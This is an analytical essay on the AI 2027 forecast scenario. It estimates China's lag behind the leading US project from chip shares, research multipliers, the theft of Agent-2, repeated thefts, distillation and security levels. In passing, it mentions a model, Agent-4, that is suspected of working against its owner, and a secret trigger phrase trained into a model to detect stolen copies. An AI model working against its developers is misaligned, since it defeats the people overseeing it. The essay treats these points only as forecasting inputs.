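Whether DeepCent is two or six months behind matters a lot because research is accelerating so quickly in 2027. OpenBrain had a multiplier of 3 in February, six months before August, and 10 by June, two months before. A six-month lag in August, the upper end of the essay's range, therefore implies a multiplier of about 3 for DeepCent, or less if its chip shortage slows it further. Combining that lag with the story's multiplier of 10 would give DeepCent the research speed of a project four months further along.

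## How to test which assumption sets the US–China gap

In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project attributes China's lag in AI 2027 to its shortage of chips, because methods, unlike chips, leak in all directions. If that is right, a forecaster could badly misjudge the theft of Agent-2 and still predict roughly the right gap. The team published enough numbers for anyone to check this by changing one assumption, keeping the others fixed, and seeing how much DeepCent's lag changes.

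### The case that compute decides

The team estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, and expects these shares to last through 2027. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 large AI computers, gives the same split.

The US has five times as many chips as China, but its lead could still be only a few months because no single American company has all of them. The AI Futures Project estimates that Google has about 15% of the world total and uses some of it for other things, OpenAI has 5–10%, and DeepSeek has barely 1%. With the project shares given earlier, 10% for China's national project and 15% to 20% for the leading American one, the American project has at most twice as many chips as the Chinese one. The team thinks this comparison is generous to China because it assumes that the US continues to enforce its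 export controls poorly, and that China pools nearly all its chips within about a year while American companies hardly pool theirs.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is slightly more favorable still to China. It expects China to use about 13% of the world's AI compute in 2027 and to devote nine tenths of that to advanced AI, which gives the national project 12%. The share held by OpenBrain, the leading American company, rises from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027, and averages 16% while it trains Agent-3 in the spring and summer of 2027. If China had its 12% by then, OpenBrain would have only four thirds as much compute.

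A newer estimate suggests a larger US lead. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, by the AI hardware research group Epoch AI, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. China's share of use would be higher if, as Dean assumes, it also uses about half of the chips in smaller countries, many of them in Malaysia and Singapore. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. It also reports that OpenAI expects more than 10 gigawatts of datacentre capacity in 2027, close to the 10 gigawatts Dean projected for the leading company. A US advantage of four to one is therefore also possible.

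### How much a shortage of chips slows research

The essay also answers the objection that China has more talent. The AI Futures Project models AIs that enlarge the research workforce a thousandfold, each as good as the best human researchers, and finds that progress is only 25 times faster because they all need the same chips for experiments. The essay argues that, by comparison, a Chinese advantage of two to four times in human talent would make little difference.

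The figure of 25 comes from AI 2027's takeoff forecast, where Kokotajlo and Lifland build it up from parts. Researchers who work 30 times faster make progress only seven times faster, because each has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought. Having 30 times as many researchers triples the pace again. Making them all as good as the best adds a factor of 2.5, but the similarity of AI copies reduces the gain. The result is 26, and a small survey of people who had worked at leading AI companies gives 24 after adjustments. A third method, which multiplies together the separate ways AI could save time, gives 417, but they set that aside because it felt too high. If 417 is closer to the truth, chips limit research much less than the essay assumes.

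Applied to smaller differences, the same estimates don't quite support the point about talent. If 30 times as many researchers triple the pace, then at a constant rate of return, doubling their number raises the pace by about 25% and quadrupling it by 56%. For compute, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a project with a tenth of the chips would keep 40% of its speed, so one with half the chips would keep 76%. A human-staffed project with half the chips and twice the talent would then run at 95% of its rival's speed, and with four times the talent it would be faster than its rival. Talent does stop mattering later in the scenario, but that is because AIs do nearly all the research by the summer of 2027.

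Half the chips also means half as many AI researchers. By the estimate for extra workers, that slows DeepCent by another 20%, and the two effects together put its base pace at an estimated 61%. Base pace is how fast DeepCent would go compared with OpenBrain if both used the same AI. A base pace of 61% to 76% seems reasonable for a project with half the chips, though the evidence is thin. The 40% figure started as 60%, the median answer of six AI safety researchers, and the forecasters lowered it because work at the frontier needs more compute.

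AI 2027 puts China's research pace in August at half of OpenBrain's. If chips alone caused that gap, research speed would be proportional to chips, a harsher assumption than the one in the takeoff forecast. Both assumptions are worth testing.

### The published multipliers

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives multipliers for both projects on the same dates. The lower two rows of this table are calculated from those multipliers.

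| | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's multiplier | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| DeepCent's multiplier | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 200 |
| DeepCent's lag, in months | 8.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Gap, in years of human research | 1.2 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 72 |

The AI Futures Project did not publish these lags and gaps, or the other results below. They follow from its multipliers if each one grows by a constant percentage per month between the dates, which is also how AI 2027's takeoff forecast fills in the values between milestones. If a multiplier grows from M₁ to M₂ over a time T, the research done in that time is

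(M₂ − M₁) × T / ln(M₂/M₁)

From April to August OpenBrain goes from 5 to 25, so in four months it does 49.7 months of human research, or 4.1 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland measure every company's multiplier on OpenBrain's staff and compute, and the lags depend on this easily overlooked definition. DeepCent's 10 means that its AIs would make a project with OpenBrain's resources go ten times faster. Two projects with the same multiplier have equally useful AIs, however many chips each has, and DeepCent's lag is the time since OpenBrain had DeepCent's multiplier. DeepCent can therefore reach 10 in August with a model no better than the one OpenBrain had in June. It would need a better model if the multiplier included its shortage of chips. DeepCent's actual speed is its multiplier times its base pace. On the estimates above, that speed is between 6 and 8 in August, compared with OpenBrain's 25.

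The supplements give different speeds for OpenBrain late in the year. Dean's compute forecast has average multipliers of 50 for the third quarter and 2,000 for the fourth, well above what the table implies. In the takeoff forecast, OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 250 in November and 2,000 in December. Using that path instead shortens DeepCent's December lag from 1.7 months to 1.3 and raises the gap from 72 years to 76, so the choice makes little difference here.

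### What the theft is worth

DeepCent steals Agent-2 in February 2027. By interpolation, OpenBrain's research-speed multiplier was 1.7 six months before the theft and 3.2 at the time of it, close to the 3 in the story. OpenBrain did about a year of human research in those six months, so a follower six months behind gains that much by stealing an up-to-date copy, if it can use everything it takes. By August, with a multiplier of 25, OpenBrain does a year of human research in about two weeks.

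The early multipliers may be too high. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts smaller speedups than the original forecast for the period before AI fully automates coding, and in 2026 the group said it had also lowered its estimate of the speedup AI was already giving when the scenario begins. But even if AI gave no speedup, a six-month lag would still be worth six months of research, so this correction can at most halve the value of the theft.

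Two weeks of OpenBrain's work may not be trivial for DeepCent, which is slower and has been using Agent-2 to do research since the spring. Whether the theft still matters depends on where DeepCent would be in August without it.

### Removing one route at a time

If DeepCent had stolen Agent-2 and never improved it, its multiplier in August would still be about 3. If it had stolen no weights but had copied each of OpenBrain's advances six months later, it would have reached OpenBrain's February level in August, also about 3. The published multiplier is 10, which neither a frozen model nor a steady six-month delay explains, so DeepCent must have built on what it stole.

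OpenBrain needed about 1.7 years of human research to get from Agent-2 to an AI with a multiplier of 10. At OpenBrain's base pace, DeepCent's published multipliers from February to August would give it 2.7 years of research, enough to make the same progress without any leaks after the theft. At half that pace, it would get only 1.35 years, and leaked methods would have to supply the rest. DeepCent therefore needs leaks only if its shortage of chips slows its base pace to below about 63% of OpenBrain's.

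This test is slightly biased toward finding leaks unnecessary. DeepCent's published multipliers come from a forecast in which secrets keep leaking until August, so some of its research speed may have come from those leaks.

A cleaner test is to ignore DeepCent's multipliers and assume it follows OpenBrain's path. If DeepCent has the same AI as OpenBrain in February, learns nothing more from OpenBrain and has a base pace of 50%, it advances half as fast at every level of ability as OpenBrain did at that level. In the six months to August it makes the progress that OpenBrain made in three, so it reaches the level OpenBrain had in May. Diminishing returns don't change this result, because DeepCent meets the same difficulties at the same stages as OpenBrain did.

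| Assumption | DeepCent's multiplier, August 2027 | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| No theft or leaks, base pace 76% | 2.3 | 7.4 months |
| No theft, everything copied six months late | 3 | 6 months |
| Agent-2 stolen but never improved | 3 | 6 months |
| Theft, no later leaks, base pace 50% | 7.5 | 3 months |
| Theft, no later leaks, base pace 76% | 14 | 1.4 months |
| Dean's published figure | 10 | 2.3 months |

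Without the theft, DeepCent is six or seven months behind in August. Without the later leaks, it is one to three months behind, depending on its base pace. The theft therefore affects the August lag more than the later leaks do, even though by then OpenBrain could repeat the stolen research in two weeks.

With the theft and no later leaks, DeepCent reaches exactly 10 at a base pace of 62%, close to the 61% estimated above for a project with half the chips. The agreement is partly luck, because DeepCent would need a base pace of 74% if it lost a month getting Agent-2 to run.

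The same calculation shows how much the result depends on the disputed compute shares. The first number in each range below is for the case where fewer chips reduce both experiments and AI workers, and the second is for the case where they reduce only experiments.

| World compute, DeepCent against OpenBrain | Base pace | August multiplier without later leaks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% against 16% | 81–89% | 16–19 | 0.6–1.1 months |
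| 10% against 20% | 61–76% | 10–14 | 1.4–2.4 months |
| 5% against 20% | 37–58% | 5–9 | 2.5–3.8 months |

With the shares in the compute forecast, DeepCent's multiplier would exceed the published 10 without DeepCent learning anything more from OpenBrain, but with a Chinese share like Epoch AI's, DeepCent would need leaks to reach 10. A forecaster who updates the compute shares but keeps the multiplier at 10 is therefore also changing the amount of leakage in the forecast, perhaps without noticing.

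All the results with a theft assume that DeepCent either already had OpenBrain's methods or got them along with the weights. Suppose instead that in February it has Agent-2, but its own methods are still six months out of date. It has to make up about a year of human research before it can train anything better. With Agent-2's help and a base pace of 76%, that takes about five months, and in August its multiplier is only 3.6. So leaks may matter most before the theft. The earlier spying in AI 2027 makes it more plausible that DeepCent could build on Agent-2 at once, but a forecast with a theft and no earlier spying would need another explanation for how it could do so.

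### Why the lag stays short while the gap grows

A simpler calculation uses both projects' published multipliers and assumes that they start level in April 2027 with the same base pace. By August, OpenBrain has done the equivalent of 4.1 years of human research and DeepCent 2.2, a gap of about two years. In calendar time, DeepCent is about 1.2 months behind. By December, the calendar lag is 1.6 months and the research gap is nearly 70 years.

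The August lag is shorter than the 2.3 months in the table of multipliers because this version leaves out DeepCent's chip shortage. By December the two methods give nearly the same lag. Both methods give a lag of between 1 and 2.5 months in August and December, while the gap grows enormously, as in the earlier example of an accelerating leader.

The gap of 70 years of human research can't be taken literally. Kokotajlo and Lifland left diminishing returns out of the multiplier and accounted for them separately, in the time humans would need to get from one milestone to the next. Setting aside the chance that a superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, their median estimates are 4 years from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, 19 from there to a superintelligent AI researcher and 95 from there to superintelligence in every field. A year of human research therefore produces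 much less progress in December than in August. DeepCent's December multiplier of 200 puts it just short of a superintelligent AI researcher, which AI 2027's takeoff forecast puts at 250. OpenBrain's 1,000 is partway from there to general superintelligence, at 2,000, so the two companies are less than one milestone apart.

One way to allow for this is to compare the total research each project has done. The takeoff forecast assumes that AI ability improves by the same proportion each time accumulated research doubles, and that a project has done roughly 15 years of research by the time it has a superhuman researcher, which OpenBrain has in August. If the two projects are level in April, OpenBrain's total is about 15 years in August and DeepCent's is 13. By December, the totals are about 103 and 34. OpenBrain goes from having done 15% more research than DeepCent to having done three times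 as much, which is a large change but far smaller than the 35-fold growth in the gap measured in years.

### Sabotage and the December figure

Dean's multipliers also include the effects of sabotage. Dean estimates that American cyberattacks cut DeepCent's multiplier by 3% in April, 10% in August and 40% in December, and that Chinese attacks cut OpenBrain's by 2%, 3% and 5%. Without these attacks, DeepCent's multiplier would be about 11 instead of 10 in August, and about 333 instead of 200 in December.

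The estimates rest partly on a poll of about ten security professionals. It asked how much better American AI would have to be at hacking for sabotage to add a month to the US lead within three months, which Dean treats as a slowdown of about a third. The answer was about 23 times better, measured by the length of hacking task an AI can do. In the forecast OpenBrain's advantage is only fourfold in August but fiftyfold in December, which is why the damage rises so sharply. (Dean's worked example for August has China cutting OpenBrain's multiplier from 27.78 to 25. That is a 10% slowdown, and the table gives 3%. The example seems to use DeepCent's percentage by mistake.)

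Removing sabotage on both sides shortens DeepCent's lag by only about a week in August and two weeks in December.

The December multiplier is a bigger problem, because Dean puts it at 200 even after a 40% slowdown. Suppose DeepCent has the published multiplier of 10 in August, learns nothing more from OpenBrain and suffers no further sabotage. Even with OpenBrain's full resources, it would stay 2.3 months behind, and its December multiplier would be about 120. With half the chips, the multiplier would be between 29 and 50.

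The story fits the lower numbers better. In the race ending, DeepCent is three months behind in November. A project that is 2.3 months behind in August and has a base pace of 76% loses about another week each month, so it would also be three months behind by November. DeepCent's multiplier would then be 25, the same as OpenBrain's in August, whereas interpolating Dean's table gives about 95.

Continuing leakage could explain the higher figures, but by then the Americans have caught the last Chinese spy. Dean may have chosen the December multipliers by judgement, without working out what they implied for the lag. A forecaster who wants to reproduce the race ending should probably use the story's three-month lag and calculate DeepCent's multiplier from it. A forecaster who keeps the multiplier of 200 should explain how DeepCent keeps learning OpenBrain's methods after August.

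### What drives the lag, the gap and the plot

Compute explains only part of DeepCent's lag, though the AI Futures Project emphasizes it. The shortage of chips determines how fast DeepCent falls behind when it receives no stolen weights or leaked methods. With half of OpenBrain's chips, it falls behind by between a quarter and two fifths of a month every month. In AI 2027, the US government's contingency plan to give OpenBrain the other American companies' chips would leave OpenBrain with 50% of the world's compute and DeepCent with 10%. DeepCent would then fall behind by between half and two thirds of a month every month. DeepCent is two months behind in August instead of seven because of the theft, helped by whatever methods it already had. Before the theft, leaks helped to keep the lag near six months.

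The size of the gap depends mostly on how fast OpenBrain's research accelerates. DeepCent's December lag of 1.7 months would equal 3.6 years of human research if OpenBrain's multiplier were still 25, as it was in August. With the published acceleration, the lag equals 72 years. Anyone who doubts that the multiplier could rise from 25 to 1,000 in four months therefore has reason to doubt the December gap too, regardless of their views on espionage or chips.

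The plot depends on the lag in September and October, when OpenBrain has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, changing course delays the company by about three months, more than its two-month lead. If DeepCent had never stolen Agent-2, and had at best kept copying OpenBrain six months late, OpenBrain could have slowed down and still been about three months ahead. Its leaders might have continued anyway, but they could not have argued that a pause of a few months would give China the lead.

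## Whether to assume one theft, repeated theft or distillation

Stealing Agent-2 cuts DeepCent's lag in August 2027 from about seven months to about two, so forecasters should choose the number of thefts they assume carefully. AI 2027 includes only one, which a reader on an online forum called naive. In the story, China is a determined, well-funded attacker with people already inside OpenBrain who know how the company built and stores its models. The reader saw no reason for such an attacker to stop at one or two thefts. The attacker might not even need the weights, because it could train a copy on the answers that OpenBrain's models give.

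One of the scenario's authors conceded much of this. The author replied that it had been a toss-up whether China would also steal Agent-3 or Agent-4, and that the team chose a single theft for two main reasons. First, OpenBrain and the US government could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and, above all, slower. Second, China was only two or three months behind through 2027, so stealing another model would help it little, especially given how long the theft would take.

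Another commenter, who had given feedback on the scenario before its release, guessed that China would have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well, but still found a single theft plausible. They had become less confident in limits on uploads, because developers were getting more out of smaller models and models might compress better than the scenario assumed. They also pointed out that stealing models "once or twice" could mean taking two thirds of them, since OpenBrain has only three main models before its security becomes good in December 2027. But a fast takeoff leaves time for only a few operations that each last months.

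### Large files and narrow connections

AI 2027 explains the lack of a second theft by the size of Agent-3, which is about ten terabytes. After losing Agent-2, OpenBrain closes many of the fast internet connections out of its datacentres, with little harm to its research. Another theft like the first would therefore take more than three months. China could still mount a much larger operation, but American intelligence agencies are confident that they would notice the preparations.

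Limiting bandwidth does almost nothing to protect methods. Dean compares two terabytes of weights a month with one kilobyte of the most useful secrets and puts the ratio at around a million, but it is actually two billion. The scenario can therefore include a single theft of weights and a leak of methods that continues until August without being inconsistent.

The protection also weakens if models shrink. In the security forecast, Dean expects the leading models to grow until early 2027 and then shrink as automated research finds more efficient designs, but also lists growing files among the obstacles to theft in 2027. If a ten-terabyte file takes three months to steal, a version a quarter of the size takes about three weeks. China might well think a three-week theft worthwhile when it is two months behind. OpenBrain could slow its connections further, but at some point that would interfere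 with its own work.

People also disagree about how much a company must give up to protect its weights. In *Robustness to state-backed hacking programs was unachievable*, an online discussion, one participant argues that a company with customers has to keep its weights in many datacentres connected to the internet, and would lose nearly all its income if it stopped. Another suggests that models used only for research could stay on protected servers. The reply was that building servers able to withstand a state-backed attack would halt training of the best models for months, if not years. OpenBrain avoids the first problem by keeping Agent-2 off the market and selling only a small version of Agent-3. The halt in training is harder to reconcile with the scenario, in which OpenBrain races ahead while it builds up its defences. Upload limits are an easy stopgap, but a forecaster who relies on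 them for more than a few months should probably include some loss of research speed.

The number of thefts to assume also depends on how the thief behaves. Banerjee writes in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* that attackers may get only one chance, but would not be surprised if they got many. The same forum thread mentions that a developer could train its model to respond to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious model that a rival released. A thief who hopes to steal again therefore has a reason to keep the copy private. OpenBrain detects the theft of Agent-2 at once, so DeepCent cannot keep the theft secret. A forecast in which the leader notices nothing should allow for more thefts, because the leader has no particular reason to tighten its security.

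### What a second theft would be worth

The argument that China has little to gain works well for a slow theft. If China starts copying OpenBrain's latest model in August and needs three months, it has that model in November. In the race ending, DeepCent is three months behind in November, so it already has a model about as good.

It works less well for a quick theft. By Dean's multipliers, DeepCent is 2.3 months behind in August, or 3.1 years of human research. An up-to-date copy would close that gap, which is about three times the gap of a year or so that the February theft closed. But DeepCent's research is much faster by August. With a base pace between 61% and 76% of OpenBrain's and no further leaks, it would need three or four months to reach OpenBrain's August level unaided. In February, when it was six months behind, it would have needed eight to ten months to reach OpenBrain's February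 level. A second theft therefore saves DeepCent less than half as much time as the first did.

Saving even two or three months could change the plot. OpenBrain's two-month lead is the main argument against pausing in October. If DeepCent had just stolen Agent-4, OpenBrain would have no lead, and any pause would put it behind. China would also be running a model that OpenBrain's safety team suspects of working against its owner, so stopping Agent-4 in America would no longer be enough.

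All of this assumes that China badly wants the best model. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, warns Americans not to assume that China shares their fixation on the most advanced models. Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, thinks Chinese companies mainly want to spread cheap models that are good enough for many uses. A follower with that aim has less reason to risk repeated thefts. However, Lohn also says that China's motives for theft are growing as the leading models become useful for hacking.

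### Thefts every few months

The gap equation can handle repeated theft without any new assumptions. Take the earlier example, in which the leader moves at a pace of 1, the follower moves at 0.5 and the leak rate is 1 per year. Without theft the gap settles at six months of research. Now let the follower steal an up-to-date model every P years, and assume generously that each theft closes the gap completely. The gap then rises and falls like the teeth of a saw, with an average of

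G* × [1 − (1 − e^(−kP))/(kP)]

The table gives the results in months of research at the leader's pace. The last column adds a two-month delay between copying each model and getting it to run.

| Time between thefts | Gap just before the next theft | Average gap | Leak rate with the same average gap | Average gap with a two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thefts | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1 | 6.0 |
| 12 months | 3.8 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
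| 6 months | 2.4 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 0.7 | 8.7 | 2.5 |

With a theft every three months, the gap never exceeds six weeks, and a forecaster could model the thefts as a fast leak and get nearly the same answer. If nothing else leaked, a theft every P years would produce exactly the same average gap as a leak rate of 2/P. For their effect on the gap, snapshot theft and continuing leakage therefore differ mainly in frequency. They also differ in cost, since a follower that learns only methods has to pay for every training run.

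The two-month delay matters more than the number of thefts. Without it, going from one theft a year to four cuts the average gap from 2.2 months to 0.7. With it, the average falls only from 3.5 months to 2.5, and more thefts can never bring it below two, because every copy is two months old when it is first used. This supports AI 2027's emphasis on lead time. A defender who cannot prevent theft can still remove much of its value by slowing it down.

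### Distillation

A follower can usually distill a rival's model by using the product and collecting its answers, without breaking into a datacentre. It can do this again whenever the leader releases something better, whereas a stolen copy becomes outdated. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese company MiniMax was collecting answers from one model when Anthropic released a newer one, and that within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model.

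Distillation mostly transfers behaviour. The follower learns what the leader's model does when someone asks it to fix a program, but not how the leader trained it to do so or what the leader plans to try next. TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* quotes Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, who analysed more than 60 Chinese papers on the subject. Cheung thinks it is comparatively easy to get a model to produce the right output, but much harder to teach it the reasoning behind the answer.

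The line between behaviour and methods is not sharp, though. According to Anthropic, distillers also use Claude to produce tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for good results. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and the grades served as the rewards. A follower that does this uses the leader's model as part of its own training process, and may gain abilities that it didn't copy from any particular answer.

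The commenter who expected a second theft thought that the security forecast should have included distillation. Distillation gives a follower only part of a model's value if most of that value comes from ordinary training on huge amounts of text. But if most of it comes from reinforcement learning, a follower with a decent model of its own could gain a great deal by copying the results. The commenter was unsure which would be true by 2027, and expected the omission to make a moderate difference to the forecast.

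Distillation from a product can only bring the follower closer to what the leader has on sale. Let H be the gap between the leader's best internal model and its best public one, and let d be the rate at which distillation closes the follower's distance from the public model. While the follower is behind the public model,

dG/dt = r_L − r_F − kG − d(G − H)

and the gap settles at

G* = (r_L − r_F + dH)/(k + d)

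With the same paces as before and both leak rates at 1, the gap is three months if the leader releases everything immediately, four and a half months if it holds its models back for three months, and six months if it holds them back for six. The six-month gap is the same as it would be without distillation, because the follower has already caught up with the public model through its own research and other leaks. Holding models back has a stronger effect in a takeoff, because the leader does far more research in a few months.

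In the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain offers Agent-0 to the public in 2025 but keeps Agent-2 to itself. In 2027, until OpenBrain starts selling Agent-3-mini in July, outsiders can distill only its 2026 models. DeepCent has the weights of Agent-2 for most of those months. By August, DeepCent's AIs are about as useful for research as OpenBrain's were in June, so it may not gain much from distilling Agent-3-mini either. The scenario can therefore leave out distillation in 2027 without making its US–China gap much less accurate. The same omission would be a serious mistake in a forecast where the leader keeps selling its best models.

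But secrecy makes theft more attractive. Lohn gives the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that was not publicly available in April 2026. Chinese researchers could not try it, so China would have had to steal it to learn what it could do. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* also describes unreleased models as the main targets, and notes that a thief could distill one into smaller models that are cheaper to run. A thief with the weights could collect as many answers as its chips allowed, and the leader could not block its account or tamper with the answers. One theft could then supply training data for a long time, though all of it would come from the same aging model.

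### The allegations of 2026

American companies and officials made several accusations in 2026, some with figures. In February, OpenAI told the US House committee on China in a memo that DeepSeek was still using distillation to "free-ride" on the work of American companies. Bloomberg's report on the memo, carried by Taipei Times (2026), says OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released R1. Just Security treats OpenAI's disclosure as support for what Anthropic reported later that month.

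Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three for catching up quickly, accounted for less than 1% of the total. It may have relied more on other companies' models, or chosen its questions better. Either way, the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a developer learned.

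The White House joined in that spring, when its technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In July, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported his more specific charge that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful public model at the time, released in June. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot began distilling the model within about six weeks of its release.

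In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the most sweeping accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it significantly shortens development. They also argue that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure is misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data.

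The advisory's dates for DeepSeek's distillation are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in the second half of 2025, long after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, or given the wrong period. The list is still evidence of which models DeepSeek used, but it can't explain how the first R1 came so close to o1 in January 2025.

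According to the advisory, MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write, analyse and improve its own software. This is not distillation, because MiniMax was using the model to do engineering work rather than training another model on its outputs. In the gap equation, it raises the follower's own pace, much as a stolen research model would. Followers can get some of AI 2027's research speedup this way whenever the leader sells a model that is good at research.

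### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation was in mainstream industrial use. AsiaOne carried the report in November as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). At a meeting in Chengdu in July, American officials had warned that some of this activity could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments.

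It is unclear whether the law prohibits distillation. Reuters describes it as legal and common elsewhere, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. Lohn is unsure whether American laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage cover it. A forecaster should not assume that a court or a treaty will soon stop it. Companies can still resist it. The security agencies advise them to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, and Anthropic is working on safeguards that would make answers less useful for training.

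One US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both claims could be true, because the largest of five factors could still account for less than half of the progress. Anthropic's claim that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models is compatible with both. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, since it sells such models and supports the export controls that distillation weakens.

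Comparing the same model trained with and without the American answers would show how much distillation improved it. The public accusations give counts of exchanges and tokens, which measure the distillers' effort but not the improvement in their models. The papers that Reuters found show how little data a project may use. In one from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

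Until someone makes that comparison, a forecaster can estimate how much the disagreement matters. The AI Futures Project's guesses about a halt implied a leak rate of about 1.6 per year, including distillation, with the follower six months behind and getting a fifth of its progress from its own research. If the leader stopped selling anything worth distilling, the follower would be a little over nine months behind a year later if distillation had been half of the leak, or seven months behind if it had been a fifth.

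## How to read the security forecast

A takeoff forecast needs an estimate of how well the leader protects its weights and its methods, because that determines what a follower can steal and how fast the rest leaks out. Dean's security forecast, a supplement to AI 2027, scores how well OpenBrain and DeepCent protect each from December 2024 to December 2027. A 3 for weights and a 3 for methods describe different kinds of protection, and neither is the probability of a theft.

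### Five levels of attacker

The scores build on *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff from leading AI companies and from government, and sorts attackers by how much effort they put into a single operation.

| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur hacker | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
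| 2 | Professional hacker on a low-priority job | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate, industrial spies or a disloyal employee | About 10 | Months | $1 million |
| 4 | Intelligence agency on a standard operation | About 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state on a top-priority operation | About 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

Security level 3 (SL3) means that an organisation can probably withstand attackers up to level 3, and so on. In AI 2027, China badly wants OpenBrain's best model and can mount a level 5 operation to steal it, so OpenBrain is not safe from China at level 3 or 4.

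Dean asks for more than RAND does. RAND's SL5 is a system that someone could "plausibly" claim would stop most top-priority operations, while the scales in AI 2027 require a 95% chance of stopping the attacker at every level. (The labels can cause confusion, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use WSL for RAND's original levels. Here it always means the AI 2027 scale.)

If a 95% chance of stopping an attack applies to each attempt separately, an attacker has better than even odds of succeeding at least once in 14 independent attempts. According to RAND, the leading states can run more than 100 level 4 operations a year, though not all against one company. Real attempts are not independent, since a defender learns from the ones it catches, but a forecaster should still estimate the number of attempts before treating a level as safe.

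### A stock and a flow

The weights security level (WSL) measures how well a company can prevent a single theft of its best model's weights. A company has WSL 4 if it has a 95% chance of stopping a level 4 attacker who is trying to steal those weights in under two months.

The secrets security level (SSL) concerns the information that leaks each month. Dean imagines selecting the 10 most useful kilobytes of the past month's information, a few pages of plain text or code. A company has SSL 4 if it has a 95% chance of preventing a level 4 attacker from getting more than one of those 10 kilobytes.

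WSL therefore describes how well a company protects a stock, and SSL how well it protects a flow. A thief who copies the weights once has the results of all the training so far, whereas a spy has to keep stealing secrets because the list starts afresh every month. If nobody has taken the weights yet, better protection for them takes full effect the day it is in place. Better protection for secrets covers only what the company discovers from then on, and the follower keeps everything it has already learned.

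Neither scale gives the leak rate k in the gap equation. Suppose the leader moves at a pace of 1 and the follower at 0.5, and the follower steals 10% of the leader's new insights each month but learns nothing else from it. The gap then grows by 0.4 years of research a year instead of 0.5. The follower would have to steal half of the new insights to keep the gap constant. The most useful kilobyte may hold much more than a tenth of the value, though. A company that falls short of SSL 5 could lose anything from just over 10% to everything in a top-priority operation, which is far too wide a range to put into a model. A forecaster has to estimate the leak rate separately and use the SSL only to judge whether that rate is likely to rise or fall.

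SSL also treats every month alike, although research from some months is worth far more. At OpenBrain's published multipliers, a month of research is worth two months of unaided human work in December 2026 and about two years in August 2027. A kilobyte from August could do much more damage than one from the previous December, even if OpenBrain's score has gone up in the meantime.

### The timeline

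Dean's figures for the last four dates are as follows.

| | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, WSL | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenBrain, SSL | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| OpenBrain staff with privileged access | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, compromised | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepCent, WSL | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepCent, SSL | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Staff with privileged access are those whose jobs let them see more than a tenth of the most useful recent information. Compromised staff are those of them who are passing it to the other side, willingly or not.

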